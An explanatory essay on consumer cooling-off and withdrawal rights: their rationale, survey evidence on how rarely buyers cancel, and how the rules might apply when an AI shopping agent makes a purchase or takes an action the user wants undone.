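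Online shopping usually involves less personal pressure, but the buyer can't examine the goods before ordering. The preamble to the 2011 EU directive gives this as the reason for the right to withdraw from distance sales, and the rules on timing and wear fit it. If she orders a suitcase, the withdrawal period starts on delivery because she learns little about it before then, and she can examine it roughly as she could in a shop. This reason is weaker when the contract is for a well-known service that she has used before.

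The third reason is that moods pass. Someone who orders a large suitcase while excited about a year of travel may overestimate how often she'll use it. She had all the facts and nobody pushed her, but a week later she may judge the purchase differently. The cooling-off period has to be long enough for the mood to fade, and three days may sometimes be too short. It is also harder to say which judgement the law should respect, because the later one is calmer, but a person can lose her nerve about a purchase she would have enjoyed.

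### Mandatory or optional

In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner explain the right as a trade-off. Having the goods for a while lets the buyer learn whether they suit her, but they lose value in that time. Suppose the €120 suitcase turns out to be too big and is worth only €30 to her. The seller could resell it for €100, and the postage is €10. Returning it creates 100 − 30 − 10 = €60 of value, because it goes to somebody who wants it.

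Now suppose the suitcase has the buyer's initials on it and would resell for only €15. She values it at €30 and postage is €10, so returning it would waste 30 + 10 − 15 = €25. With a full right of withdrawal, she would return it anyway, because the €120 refund would leave her with €110 after postage. This is a good economic reason to exclude personalised goods. Charging for wear also discourages waste. If taking the suitcase on a trip does €40 of damage, a buyer who has to pay for it will use the suitcase before returning it only if the use is worth more than €40 to her.

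Somebody still has to pay for the value that goods lose through ordinary inspection. If opening a suitcase lowers its resale value by €20 and buyers return one order in five, returns cost the seller €4 per order, or €5 for each suitcase that a customer keeps. A traveller replacing a suitcase with the same model learns nothing from the right, but she pays the €5 if the seller passes the cost on. Ben-Shahar and Posner therefore argue against making the right mandatory for every sale, since that prevents a buyer and seller from agreeing to waive it for a lower price when both would prefer to.

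In *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), Horst Eidenmüller argues that whether a withdrawal right should be mandatory depends on the reason for it. He accepts a mandatory right for doorstep sales, where the seller's tactics may have distorted what the buyer wants. For distance sales, he would let consumers choose between contracts with and without the right, the latter presumably at a lower price.

Defenders of mandatory rights reply that a seller who can pressure someone into a purchase can also pressure her into giving up the right to cancel it. The Federal Trade Commission made this argument when the Direct Selling Association, a trade group, asked it to let companies use their own return policies in place of the official notice. The association pointed out that these policies were often more generous than the rule, but the Commission refused because, without a federal minimum, the right would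 become negotiable during the sales talk. This is a strong argument for doorstep sales, where Eidenmüller would keep the right mandatory anyway.

For online sales, a better argument against making the right optional is that a buyer whose mood makes her sure she'll love the suitcase will also be sure she doesn't need to pay €5 for the right to return it. The people who most need the protection are therefore likely to decline it. An optional right could also become expensive. If only hesitant buyers choose it and half of them return the goods, the €20 loss on each return adds €20 to the price of each suitcase kept, instead of €5. Some of those buyers would then give up the right too, and the price would rise further if the remaining buyers were even more likely to return things.

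Eidenmüller's distinction seems right in principle, but in practice it depends on how sellers present the choice. A website could preselect the cheaper contract and mention the loss of the withdrawal right in small print. The EU's rule on downloads shows how hard it is to offer a real choice even with safeguards. A person who wants to watch a film tonight has to agree to an immediate start and accept that she will lose the right to withdraw, so we can infer little from her consent about whether she would have paid to keep that right.

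## Whether people use the right to change their minds

A right to cancel helps a buyer only if she uses it, or if the seller treats her better because she might. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, asked US sellers how often their customers cancelled. In 2010, research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer. Of those, 155 gave customers written notice of their right to cancel within three days. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right aloud.

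Cancellation was rare either way. Of all the sellers, 64% reported cancellation rates below 1%, and only 3% reported rates of 10% or more. Sovern suggests that many buyers never read the written notice, and that hearing the seller mention the right makes cancelling seem acceptable.

The sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the gap may have other causes. One seller mentioned it when a customer was hesitating, and a hesitant customer is more likely to cancel anyway. Whether a seller answers "never" also depends on how many customers it has. If 1% of buyers cancel, a contractor with 20 customers has an 82% chance of never having seen a cancellation, while one with 500 customers has less than a 1% chance. If the sellers who didn't mention the right were smaller firms on average, that would explain some of the difference.

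Another comparison in the survey is less reliable. Of the sellers who mentioned the right to cancel, 43% reported a cancellation rate of at least 1%, compared with 20% of those who did not. But eleven sellers, all of whom had mentioned the right, gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. If they meant less than 1%, the share falls from 43% to about 33%.

Nearly nine in ten of the businesses refused to take part. Sovern suspects that those that answered were more conscientious than the rest, so their customers may have had less reason to cancel. Door-to-door sellers, the target of the early rules, had become too rare to survey.

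### How many buyers cancel

Older studies that Sovern reviews also found that people rarely used the right. In 1969, researchers at the *Yale Law Journal* asked dealers in Connecticut about a new one-day cooling-off period. Only seven said that a customer had used it. About 40 dealers, or 90% of those who replied, had let customers cancel before the law required it.

Two 1981 studies examined the Federal Trade Commission's three-day rule. In the first, interviewers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none of the buyers covered by the rule had used it to cancel. In the second, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. Among companies that reported any cancellations, the average rate was 6%. The 6% gives each of these companies equal weight, whereas the 0.3% is a share of all contracts and so depends mostly on the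 largest sellers. Seven executives reported rates of 20% or more, well above both figures, and their companies may be the ones the rule was meant for.

The figures in Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) look much higher. The Australian state's consumer agency commissioned telephone interviews with 1,500 people in mid-2008 and estimated that 8% of Victorians had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. At first, 19% said they had, but the researchers counted only people whose purchase and timing fell within the law. About 43% of Victorians had made or cancelled a purchase that the law covered, so nearly one in five of that group had used the right at least once.

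The one-in-five figure is the share of people who used the right, which may differ from the share of contracts cancelled. Someone who signed five contracts and cancelled only one still counts. People may also misremember what they did up to two years earlier. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that hardly anybody cancels.

People used the right much more for some purchases than for others. Of the 133 people in the sample who had cancelled a contract, 59% had cancelled gas or electricity, and 80% had bought over the phone or at the door. None had cancelled a building or retirement village contract. Cancelling an energy contract usually means staying with the old supplier, which takes little effort and doesn't cut off anyone's heating. Most cancellers found the process easy, 92% paid nothing to cancel, and almost all said they would do it again.

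How sellers present the right also affects how many people use it. A telecommunications company told the Victorian researchers that 20% of its customers cancelled while its sales staff were using the cooling-off period to persuade people to sign. After it told them to stop, the rate fell to 5%. Another company sold wealth-education courses at seminars, which the law mostly didn't cover. The one time it promoted a cooling-off period, about 70% of buyers asked for a refund, and it didn't promote one again. These are individual sellers' recollections, but they suggest that many purchases can be doubtful even when few are cancelled.

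### Why more people don't cancel

The simplest explanation for why most buyers don't cancel is that they are satisfied. In the 1981 consumer study, only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and only seven were unhappy before the goods arrived. Fred McChesney, a critic of the US rule, argued in 1984 that it dealt with a problem that barely existed. But Consumer Affairs Victoria found much more regret. About 24% of buyers had been dissatisfied or had second thoughts at some point, rising to 37% for doorstep sales and 49% for phone sales. Satisfaction can't explain why so many unhappy buyers don't cancel.

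Low use could also mean that the right is working. A seller who expects pressured customers to cancel may stop pressuring them, and then few customers have a reason to cancel. The telecommunications company changed its sales pitch for roughly this reason, since each cancelled sale wasted its staff's time. Before the US rule took effect, officials in several states reported that complaints had fallen sharply after their own cooling-off laws began.

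Sovern doubts that cancellation, being so rare, can deter a dishonest seller. If pressure wins a seller ten extra sales and one of those buyers cancels, the seller is still nine sales ahead. Such a seller can even use the right to cancel in its own defense. When First Alliance, a predatory lender, was criticized over one loan, it replied that the borrower had had two chances to cancel. In Victoria, high-pressure selling continued despite the law, and one salesman spent up to four hours in a family's home demonstrating an education package.

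A buyer can also benefit from the right without cancelling, and a count of cancellations doesn't include these cases. A man in Victoria bought an alarm system and then learned that it needed a new power outlet costing $150. He told the company he would cancel unless it paid for the outlet, and it did.

Ignorance explains some of the low use. About a third of Victorian buyers didn't know when they bought that they had a cooling-off period. Among used-car buyers who did know, only 34% correctly said it lasted three days. Of the people who cancelled, 71% had heard about the right from the salesperson, compared with 57% of all buyers who knew about it. This fits Sovern's finding about telling buyers aloud, though sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways. But 80% of buyers in the 1981 study said they had heard about the right before they agreed to buy, and none of them used it.

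Some people who know about the right and regret the purchase still don't use it. Psychologists have found that people value an object more once they own it, a pattern called the endowment effect. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had. The effect can begin before delivery, since people given a voucher for one of two restaurants came to prefer that restaurant.

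Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes a more direct test. Harrison and Josh Newton, a colleague at Deakin University in Australia, presented 759 people with cooling-off and opt-in choices in an online survey. When people had a cooling-off period, they kept their first choice even if the alternative was subjectively better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

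Harrison concludes that cooling-off periods don't overcome people's reluctance to reverse a decision. That seems too strong, because thousands of Victorians do cancel. People answering an online survey also don't have the worry of a real debt, which might push some of them to cancel. Harrison doesn't say in the article what the products were or how many people faced each choice, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

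Inertia can't be the whole explanation either. As Sovern points out, if buyers would never cancel, it wouldn't matter whether the seller mentioned the right to cancel. The two causes probably work together. A reminder from the seller may be enough for somebody who is already fairly sure she made a mistake, but not for somebody who is only uneasy. Embarrassment can hold people back too. In the 1981 study, about a quarter of the very small group of dissatisfied buyers who took no action said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

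Finally, buyers may not regret a purchase until the cooling-off period has ended. In the 1981 study, 82% of buyers received the goods after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel without seeing what they had bought. When Consumer Affairs Victoria asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, the most common answer, from 23%, was that the period had passed. Another 16% hadn't thought of cancelling, and 9% said it seemed too hard. One couple paid about $8,000 for a children's education package after a salesman told them that their children were behind at school. The children lost interest after the ten days had ended. The mother doubted that the right to cancel would have helped, because she had bought the package believing it would work and hadn't yet given it a proper try.

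For purchases that take time to judge, such as courses and gym memberships, the best-supported explanation for why buyers don't cancel in time is that they regret the purchase only after the cooling-off period ends. For phone and doorstep sales of familiar services, not knowing about the right and not getting around to using it seem more important, since a buyer can compare two electricity tariffs within a few days.

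### What data would separate the explanations

A cancellation rate alone doesn't show how well a cooling-off right works. If 1% of buyers cancel and only 1% regretted the purchase in time, the right helped everyone who needed it. If 20% regretted it in time, the right helped only one in twenty of them. Researchers therefore need to know when each buyer first had doubts, whether she knew about the right then, and what she did next. The Victorian interviewers asked about all of these except when the doubts began, which is needed to distinguish buyers who regretted the purchase too late from those who had doubts in time but didn't act out of inertia.

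| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Buyers are satisfied | Few buyers have doubts before the deadline, even where no cooling-off law applies |
| Sellers have stopped pressuring people | Pressure and complaints fall after a law begins, but not in similar places without one |
| Buyers don't know about the right | Cancellations rise when sellers tell a randomly chosen group of buyers aloud |
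| Buyers know but don't act | Informed buyers with early doubts keep the purchase, and cancel more often when cancelling takes less effort |
| Regret comes too late | Cancellations rise when the period is longer or starts at delivery |

The 1981 consumer study included a weak test of this kind. Some US states had cooling-off laws for phone sales and others didn't. In states with a law, 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. The samples were small, and people in states without a law were slightly more likely to believe that they could cancel, so the satisfaction figures can't establish whether the laws made a difference. Sovern suggests a larger survey along the same lines.

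The electronic withdrawal function that the EU has required since June 2026 offers a better way to test why people don't withdraw, because countries introduced it at different times. If withdrawals rise in one country soon after the button appears, while a neighbour still lacks it, effort was probably part of what stopped people. If withdrawals barely change, it becomes more likely that people were satisfied or regretted the purchase too late. Researchers would also have to check that traders hadn't changed their own return policies in the meantime.

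### Shops where returns are common

People often reverse purchases in some settings. US shops took back goods worth 8.77% of sales in 2012, according to National Retail Federation figures that Sovern cites. The total includes unwanted gifts and fraud, and most shoppers had the goods in their hands when they decided, so the comparison with building contracts is loose. Still, the figure suggests that people have no general aversion to changing their minds.

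Many shops offer generous returns that no law requires, and they have a commercial reason to do so. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers and found that lenient policies increased purchases more than returns. Longer return periods tended to reduce returns, perhaps because buyers grew attached to the goods or felt no urgency to act.

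A right to cancel can therefore lead people to buy things they wouldn't otherwise buy. This harms them if they overestimate how likely they are to use it. Suppose a €120 suitcase has an even chance of suiting the buyer. It is worth €150 to her if it does and €40 if it doesn't, and returning it costs €10 in postage. Without a right to return it, she would lose €25 on average, so she wouldn't buy it. If she were certain to return a bad suitcase, she would gain €10 on average. But if she returns bad purchases only 30% of the time, she loses €14.50 on average and would have been better off without the right. To break even, she would have to return them about 71% of the time.

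Sellers disagree about whether the legal right to cancel makes buyers more willing to buy. When Sovern asked them, 31% said it did and 58% said it didn't. The effect may be weaker for contractors than for shops, since few people hire a builder expecting to cancel.

Being able to change a choice may also make people less happy with it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students choose which of their prints to keep and let only some of them change their minds later. Those students liked their prints less, although students had expected the option to make no difference. In a further study, most people still wanted the option. People apparently start to see a choice's good points sooner when they know it is final. The finding concerns a modest loss of enjoyment over a photograph, so it is a poor reason to deny somebody a way out of an $8,000 contract. It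 matters more for small purchases that people would have been content with anyway.

### Waiting before the purchase is final

Most of the rights discussed so far let a buyer cancel a contract she has already made. A waiting period instead stops her from completing the purchase until some time has passed. Even when the two last equally long, they can have opposite effects on a buyer who does nothing. The purchase stands if she forgets about her right to cancel, but it never happens if she has to confirm it after a wait and forgets.

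People seem much more willing to leave before they commit than after. Builders told Consumer Affairs Victoria that 20% to 25% of their customers dropped out during the 12 to 15 weeks of quotes, soil tests and drawings before the final contract. Hardly any cancelled in the five business days after signing. Retirement villages had to wait at least 21 days between giving someone the documents and letting them sign, and no village operator in the study could recall a resident cancelling in the three days after signing. This is partly because people with doubts had already left and those who stayed had thought about it for weeks. The low cancellation rate after signing suggests that the later cooling-off period adds little, though it isn't a sign of failure.

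Harrison would extend the wait to all sales in the home. A signed contract would take effect only if the buyer contacted the company between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller couldn't contact the buyer in the meantime, so it couldn't renew the pressure. This would protect people who signed only to get the salesperson to leave, as one person in Victoria did with a mortgage broker. It would also cancel purchases that people wanted but forgot to confirm. Harrison's experiment suggests that this could happen often, because about 30% of participants responded only after the seller got in touch.

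Michel and Stenzel (2018), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, compare a mandatory wait with a right to return the product. In their model, a single seller sets the price, and buyers may give too much weight to their present mood when they predict how much they will enjoy the product. A buyer who has to wait confirms her order before she receives anything, so she still relies on a prediction, while a buyer who can return the product decides once she knows what it is worth to her. They show that neither policy is always better for buyers, and either can leave them no better off because the seller adjusts the price.

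An example with invented figures, which leaves out postage and the seller's costs, shows why. Suppose a rowing machine is worth €100 to a buyer who feels motivated when it arrives and nothing to one who doesn't. Everyone has a 60% chance of feeling motivated at any given time, so the machine is worth €60 on average. A buyer who gives her present mood half the weight in her prediction expects a value of €80 when she is motivated and €30 when she isn't. With no policy, the seller earns most by charging €80 and selling to the motivated 60%, who lose €20 each on average.

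If buyers must wait and confirm, only the 36% who are motivated both times will pay €80. That brings in €28.80 per potential customer, whereas everyone will pay €30. The seller therefore cuts the price to €30, and buyers gain €30 each on average. With free returns, a motivated buyer will order the machine at any price up to €100, because she can return it if her enthusiasm has gone. The seller charges €100, the 36% who order and keep the machine pay exactly what it is worth to them, and no buyer gains or loses.

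The result changes if buyers give four-fifths of the weight to their mood. They then predict €92 when motivated and €12 when not. To sell to everyone, the seller would have to charge €12, so it keeps the price at €92 even with a wait, and the people who confirm still lose an average of €32 each. The table gives the average gain or loss per potential customer.

| Weight on present mood | No policy | Wait and confirm | Free returns |
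|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −€12 | +€30 | €0 |
| Four-fifths | −€19 | −€12 | €0 |

A wait works better in the first case because it makes hasty customers less profitable. Free returns work better in the second because renewed enthusiasm can't mislead buyers who already have the machine. The model leaves out some of what the surveys found. For example, its buyers always return a product that isn't worth the price, whereas many real buyers would keep it. Including this inertia would make returns look worse.

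In Michel and Stenzel's model, a regulator can tell whether a mandatory wait helped buyers just by knowing whether sales rose or fell. For a return policy, even sales, prices and return rates together may not be enough, because buyers with accurate predictions and buyers misled by their mood can produce the same figures. The regulator would also need to know how many people might have bought the product, which is rarely possible.

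The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to make first-time crypto investors wait at least 24 hours before showing them an offer they can accept. Firms must then give the options to continue and to leave equal prominence. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reports on visits to a sample of firms. All of them had the 24-hour wait, but several didn't offer a clear choice to leave afterward, or made that choice less prominent. Some let customers pay money in during the wait without explaining the fee for withdrawing it, which gives a customer with doubts a reason to carry on.

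The FCA was checking whether firms complied, not whether the wait changes anyone's decision. To measure the wait's effect, firms could count how many people request an offer and never return, and compare total sales before and after the rule. They would also need to ask the people who left why they did. Some will have changed their minds about investing, but others may have found the process annoying and bought the same coins from an overseas firm that ignores the rule.

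## Who can cancel when an agent made the purchase

The buyers in those surveys and models all made their own purchases. Suppose instead that a user asks her agent to find a beginner's Portuguese course. The agent chooses a set of recorded lessons for €90 from a shop in the EU. At the checkout, it ticks a box agreeing that the download can start immediately and that she will lose her right to withdraw once it does. Then it clicks the button to pay. She finds out the next morning and doesn't want the course.

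### Whether there is a contract

In the US, an agent's purchase can create a valid contract. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14 of the Act, two programs, called "electronic agents", can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act's official comments allow for the possibility that programs might one day act autonomously, and leave courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

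The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries can adopt, takes a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract is not invalid only because no person reviewed what the software did. Under article 7, the software's action counts as the action of the person who used it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide whose action it was. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and consumer protection law takes precedence over this one, so it doesn't change the right of withdrawal.

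EU law mostly leaves the rules for forming contracts to its member states. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, examined how EU consumer law would apply to software that buys things for people. Its *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) treats everything the software does as the consumer's own act. The contract is then between a consumer and a trader, as if she had clicked the button herself, so she keeps her right of withdrawal.

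This is the opinion of legal experts, and the Institute suggested adding a sentence to the EU directive to make the point explicit. But the opposite view would be hard to defend, because shoppers would lose their legal protection just by using an assistant. If the agent had ordered a suitcase, its involvement would hardly matter, because the 14 days would start on delivery, when the user would presumably notice it.

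### The ticked box

The course is harder because the agent may have given up her right to withdraw. Under the EU directive, she loses that right only if she gave express consent and acknowledgement and the shop sent a confirmation. She should first check whether it did, because without the confirmation she can still withdraw, whether or not the agent's tick was valid.

If the confirmation did arrive, the question is whether the agent's tick counts as her consent. The argument that it does starts from the Institute's rule that the agent's purchase is hers, which would make its tick hers too. The shop saw a completed form and had no way of knowing what she had told the agent. People also already shop through others. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS compares a shopping agent with a personal assistant or relative who buys something online with the consumer's card.

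The argument against counting an agent's tick as the buyer's acknowledgement is that the law requires the acknowledgement so that she knows what she is giving up. An agent that ticks every box needed to finish a checkout tells her nothing. The directive otherwise stops consumers from giving up the right to cancel, and this exception would become very wide if software could accept it for them without their seeing it.

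The answer should probably depend on what the user authorised. If the agent showed her the box and she approved it, her consent is as good as if she had ticked it herself. If she said "buy it and download it now", she agreed to the immediate start, but nothing suggests she knew she was losing her right to cancel. If she asked only for a course, her case for cancelling is stronger still. The shop could reply that she chose the agent and should bear the risk of how it behaves. Both readings are arguable, and most people wouldn't go to court over €90.

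UK rules also require a consumer to acknowledge explicitly that her order obliges her to pay, usually by pressing a button with a label such as "Buy now". CMS doubts that this rule makes sense when she tells an agent to buy any blue T-shirt in her size for £30 to £40 and never sees the one it picks.

### Notice shown only to the agent

Suppose the agent had instead enrolled her in a 30-day online course with a tutor, which is a service. The withdrawal period for a service starts when the two sides agree to the contract, even if the user doesn't know about it yet. If the agent enrolled her on 1 December 2026 and mentioned it in a weekly summary on 8 December, she would have seven days left to withdraw, until 15 December.

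That assumes the shop properly told her about her right to cancel. If only the agent saw the notice, and notice to the agent doesn't count, the period runs for up to 12 months more, until 15 December 2027.

CMS suggests that a regulator might accept notice to the agent alone if the agent is acting personally for the consumer. The European Law Institute is more cautious and assumes that the consumer receives the trader's required information at the same time as her assistant does. If the assistant finds further information by itself, the Institute would treat her as knowing only what she can look up, for example in a log the assistant keeps.

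The Institute's position seems better for the user, since a notice she can't see can't remind her that she can withdraw. It also adds little work for the shop, because most shops email the buyer anyway. The case is harder when an agent manages her inbox and files the email before she reads it. The shop has then done what it can, and the fault lies with the agent or the way she set it up.

The agent might also cancel for her. The UNCITRAL model law covers ending contracts as well as forming them, so a country that enacts it can't reject a cancellation merely because software sent it without human review. The Institute proposed that shops design their electronic withdrawal function so that a consumer's assistant can use it.

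### When the agent buys the wrong thing

US buyers depend more on the rules about mistakes, because the federal cooling-off rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online. One such rule is Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake she makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", such as a shop's ordering software, if that software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. Once she learns of it, she must promptly tell the other side that she didn't mean to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if told to. She must also not have used what she received or benefited from it.

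The rule was written for somebody who types 30 instead of 3 on a website that takes the order without showing it to her again. It is much less useful to somebody whose own agent orders 30, because the rule covers errors made by the individual, and here her software made the error. If her mistake was a careless instruction to her agent, she made it in dealing with her own agent, and the rule covers only errors made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person".

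A court could perhaps read the section more generously and treat the agent's error as the user's, as it would treat the agent's purchase. Even then, the shop could argue that the user had a chance to correct the order, because most online shops show an order summary before payment and the agent could have corrected the order there.

The result may differ if the shop runs the assistant, because the customer is then dealing with another person's electronic agent. If she misspeaks and the assistant places the order without checking it with her, section 10 could apply. It is less clear whose agent the assistant is when an independent company runs it and takes a commission from the shop.

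The seller can't use the small print to override section 10 where it applies. The District of Columbia's version, reproduced in Justia's *Section 28-4909*, bars the parties from varying the rule by agreement. If section 10 doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract.

Two newer texts deal directly with a person's own software. One is Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which countries can leave out. It stops the other side from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

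The European Law Institute's (ELI) 2023 report held the consumer to everything her digital assistant did. In April 2025, the Institute's members adopted a different approach in model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions count as the consumer's if it departs from what people could reasonably expect of it. The rules are proposals that no court has to follow.

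Suppose the user asked for one copy of the European Portuguese course. The table compares an agent that buys 30 copies for €2,700 with one that buys a single copy of the Brazilian Portuguese course.

| Rule | Status | 30 copies | Brazilian course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10, Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Law in most of the US | Probably no help | Probably no help |
| Article 8, UNCITRAL model law | Optional, and only where enacted | She can probably escape, because the shop should have found the order odd | She is bound, because the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake |
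| Article 22, European Law Institute's model rules | Proposal | She can probably escape | Depends on how reliable people can expect the agent to be |

Small mistakes are probably more common than large ones, and users have the least protection against them. Both newer texts also depend on what somebody could reasonably expect from an agent, which is awkward because language models are well known to make errors. If a provider warns users about mistakes, a shop may find it easier to argue that a particular mistake was to be expected. UNCITRAL's guide says that information about how a system works can be relevant, but that users may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive.

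Article 8 also applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so a shop's terms could exclude it unless consumer law prevents this. The US rule from 1999 is stronger on this point, although it covers fewer mistakes.

Protecting the user moves the loss to somebody else. At the Institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether it was fair to traders to let consumers out of a contract when their assistants behave unpredictably. The shop that sold the Brazilian course did nothing wrong and has no control over the agent. This is a good reason to make the agent's provider pay for such mistakes instead.

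### Objecting before the contract binds

The Institute's 2023 report proposes that consumers be bound by their assistants' purchases only if they can control the assistants. It also proposes a short period in which the consumer can object before the contract becomes binding, for example after an alert on her phone. Article 6 of the 2025 rules requires suppliers to build in a confirmation step or a chance to object, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

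The Institute considered a new right to withdraw from contracts made by assistants, but decided against it because consumers can already withdraw from many of them. That reasoning is fair for suitcases but weaker for the downloaded course, where the right may already have been lost, and for flights and hotels, where it never existed. For those, the Institute would rather reconsider the list of exclusions than create a special right for people who use assistants. A special right would let a traveller cancel a hotel room because her agent booked it, while a traveller who booked the same room herself could not.

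### What regulators said in 2026

On 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance says that businesses are responsible for their AI agents as they are for their employees, even if another company built the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law it explains is.

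The guidance is about agents that businesses use. It would cover a company that offers a shopping agent as a service, but it doesn't address whether the agent's purchase binds the user to the shop.

The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a person's shopping and subscriptions and alerts her before "high-impact or irreversible decisions". The suggested safeguards, which the paper calls illustrative, include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. The paper doesn't specify who would be liable. The law firm CMS calls the position on shopping agents in the UK "uncertain and untested".

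The European Commission's main plan is the Digital Fairness Act. In its February 2026 report, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, the think tank CERRE expected the proposal in the last quarter of the year. The proposal won't change anyone's rights until the EU's legislators adopt it. At the webinar in June 2025, Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer welcomed the legal certainty that the Institute's model rules offered, but warned that some of the obligations were too rigid and could hold back innovation. The Commission may therefore not adopt the model rules as they stand.

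### Claims against the provider and the card company

If the user can't cancel the course, she may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The European Law Institute treats the supply of the agent as a separate contract. An agent that does something neither its supplier nor the consumer anticipated may not meet the standard EU law sets for digital services, and the supplier would then have to put things right. The Institute admits that such claims may be difficult in practice. She would need to show what she asked for and what the agent did, so a record of both would help.

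CMS explains that if a provider's terms of use excluded all liability to consumers, the exclusion would be unfair and unenforceable under UK law. A narrower limit, such as a cap on compensation, might be enforceable if it is fair and clearly written.

Buyers who paid by card have another route, but it works better when the seller is dishonest or failing than when the agent made a mistake. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank tries to recover the money from the seller's bank under the card network's rules, typically because goods never arrived or weren't as described. In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes a credit card company jointly responsible if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. It applies to items costing between £100 and £30,000, so it wouldn't cover the €90 course.

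The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so neither route fits well. The user could say she never authorised the payment, but she gave the agent her card and asked it to buy a course. Her argument would be stronger if the agent had ignored a spending limit or bought something she hadn't asked for. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the UK consumer organisation Which?, Downes reports that nobody yet knows whether chargeback and Section 75 cover purchases made within an AI platform. She explains that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale.

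Even a successful chargeback only reverses the payment. If the contract is still valid, the shop can ask the user for the €90 again. CMS notes that some users of OpenClaw, a personal agent, give it a prepaid debit card. This limits the agent's spending to the card's balance, but doesn't give the user a right to cancel anything it buys.

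## What cooling-off law suggests for the design of agents

Shops and banks often have no duty to reverse what an agent did, so much of a user's protection has to come from the agent's own design. Some published work already borrows from cooling-off law. The European Law Institute, for example, proposes giving users time to object before a contract made by an assistant becomes binding. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether an agent's transaction should count as final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long the user should have to do so. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, proposes that AI products that make purchases tell users about cooling-off periods and remind them that they can cancel.

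These proposals concern purchases. Extending them to files and emails, and matching each part of the legal right to a feature of an agent, is an untested argument by analogy.

### A counterpart for each part of the right

An agent's undo window should start when the user opens the notice of an action, because she can't judge the action before she knows about it. The EU withdrawal period for goods similarly starts on delivery. Suppose the agent deletes her team's itineraries at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026, and she next checks her messages at 9 a.m. on Monday. A 48-hour window that starts with the deletion, like Railway's, closes on Sunday evening. One that starts when she opens the notice runs until 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

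The system then has to keep a copy of the files for longer. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy can make a change count as restorable only if the developer declares how long the system will keep the copy. A longer window also gives colleagues more time to build on the change, so undoing it may require a merge.

The notice should reach the user without her having to look for it. Sovern found that sellers who mentioned the right to cancel aloud had more cancellations, and some of Harrison's participants responded only after a reminder. A flight booking listed among forty file edits in a log is easy to miss, much like small print. The agent should send a separate message giving the flight's price, cancellation fee and cancellation deadline, and remind her before the deadline if she hasn't opened it.

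Cancelling an agent's action should be as easy as requesting it. If the user booked a flight with one sentence, one sentence should cancel it, plus a second step to prevent accidents, as on the EU's withdrawal button. Online shopping is far from this. In an example from the design agency Ergomania, an agent buys an office chair with a single-use card and can't return it, because the shop has no customer account to log in to and its returns system doesn't accept the agent's credentials. A user whose agent buys through an API may also never see the withdrawal button. Users should be able to undo one action at a time. In another example, an agent upgrades a software subscription from €15 to €150 a month, and the owner can reverse this only by revoking all of the agent's permissions.

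Withdrawal law also specifies who returns what, by when and at whose expense. An agent's provider could, for example, promise to restore files within an hour and submit cancellations the same day, and state what will still be different afterward. Small differences are easy to overlook. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a database table that a tool had just created, the database kept an empty internal table that hadn't been there before.

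The promise should also cover the €20 cancellation fee. According to Ergomania, the US retailer Target's terms treat purchases by its shopping agent as authorised by the customer, while American Express introduced protection in April 2026 against charges caused by a registered agent's error. It would probably be fair for the user to pay the fee if she changed her mind, and for the provider to pay it if the agent booked the wrong week.

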